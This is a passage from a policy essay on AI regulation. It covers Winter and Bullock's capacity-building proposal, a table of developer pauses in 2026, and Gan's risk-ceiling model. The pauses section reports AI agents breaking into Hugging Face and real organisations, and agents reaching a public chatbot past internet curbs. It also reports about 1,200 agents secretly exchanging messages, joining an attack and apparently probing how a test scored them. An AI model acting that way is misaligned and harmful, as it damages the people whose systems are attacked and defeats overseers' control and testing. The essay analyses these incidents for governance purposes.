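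Their measures include reporting duties, outside audits, protection for employees who report dangers, government testing of models and better security against the theft of weights. They think these would cost companies very little. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

The "radical" part is the government spending on such measures, which Winter and Bullock think should be almost unlimited because AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that even a 5 percent chance that the money isn't wasted justifies spending it. That reasoning has the same fault as the catastrophe principle, since it would support nearly any programme with a small chance of helping. It gives a government no way to choose between hiring 200 engineers and building a better testing laboratory,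 and there may not be enough good engineers for both.

Their proposal keeps open the option to regulate, whereas Arrow and Fisher wanted to keep open the option not to build. The two aims are compatible only if AI does not become entrenched in the meantime. If thousands of companies come to depend on a model while the government trains its inspectors, the option to restrict the model still formally exists but is much harder to use.

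In the two-period example, the inspectors add nothing if full release cannot be undone, and release is still worth 0. If the harm falls evenly over both periods and the inspectors can notice it and stop the second half, release is worth 9. If they always notice it but the government acts on their warning only half the time, release is worth 4.5.

Those last 4.5 points are the main weakness of building capacity without a trigger. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, but mostly leave the responsible authorities to decide when action is needed. They admit that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to require it. A reader who commented on Bullock's shorter version of the argument thought this was the harder problem. An agency with excellent information but no agreed threshold may spend the decisive months arguing about what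 the information means.

Other critics fear the opposite, that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the power to collect reports is hard to abuse. An agreed trigger would also help here if the law barred the agency from imposing strong restrictions before the trigger was met.

### The pauses of 2026

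All these plans depend on somebody being able to stop. Several of the leading developers did stop for a while, although by 2026 they had large revenues and close competitors, which made it reasonable to doubt that they would.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models by reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of this kind | Until 28 August |
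| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Training of its next model | Six weeks planned |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end |

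*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's first two pauses, which followed its discovery in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. While the largest run was still on hold, METR reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. A developer that knows this can look for hidden communication between agents, which testing one agent at a time would miss.

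Anthropic announced its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after reviewing old test runs and finding that its models had broken into real organisations.

Reports give different reasons for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to the model that reached a public chatbot during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI published training guidelines that month in response to its slow handling of the chatbot incident. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it must have resumed at least some testing of its best models within eight weeks.

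Anthropic made its November decisions before a release instead of after a break-in. It had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. If the six-week delay to training began on the day of the announcement, it would end in January 2027, so it was too early in December to judge whether Anthropic had kept to it or what it had learned. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

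In every case the company chose to stop without a government order. That counts in the companies' favour, but it also means they could decide when to start again.

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back even though its rivals did not pause. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after OpenAI shelved 6.1. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and expected to have another model soon, so it still had a product to sell. These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for weeks after an alarming discovery, but none of them shows that one could stop for a year, or while a competitor was clearly ahead.

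Safety may require something closer to a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considered a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1 percent, but won't delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. Gan took the other figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

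Without new safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times (2 to the power of 5.8 is about 57). If all the company's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has at most 30 months (18 plus the permitted delay of 12). If safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent entirely on it would not be enough.

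In Gan's best plan, the company does safety research first and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the company can later develop at the old speed with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which both promises hold.

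Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. A company that paused could help measure it by running the same safety tests before and after the pause and publishing both sets of results. If two months of work hardly changed the scores, a regulator would have reason to doubt that a year's delay would be enough.
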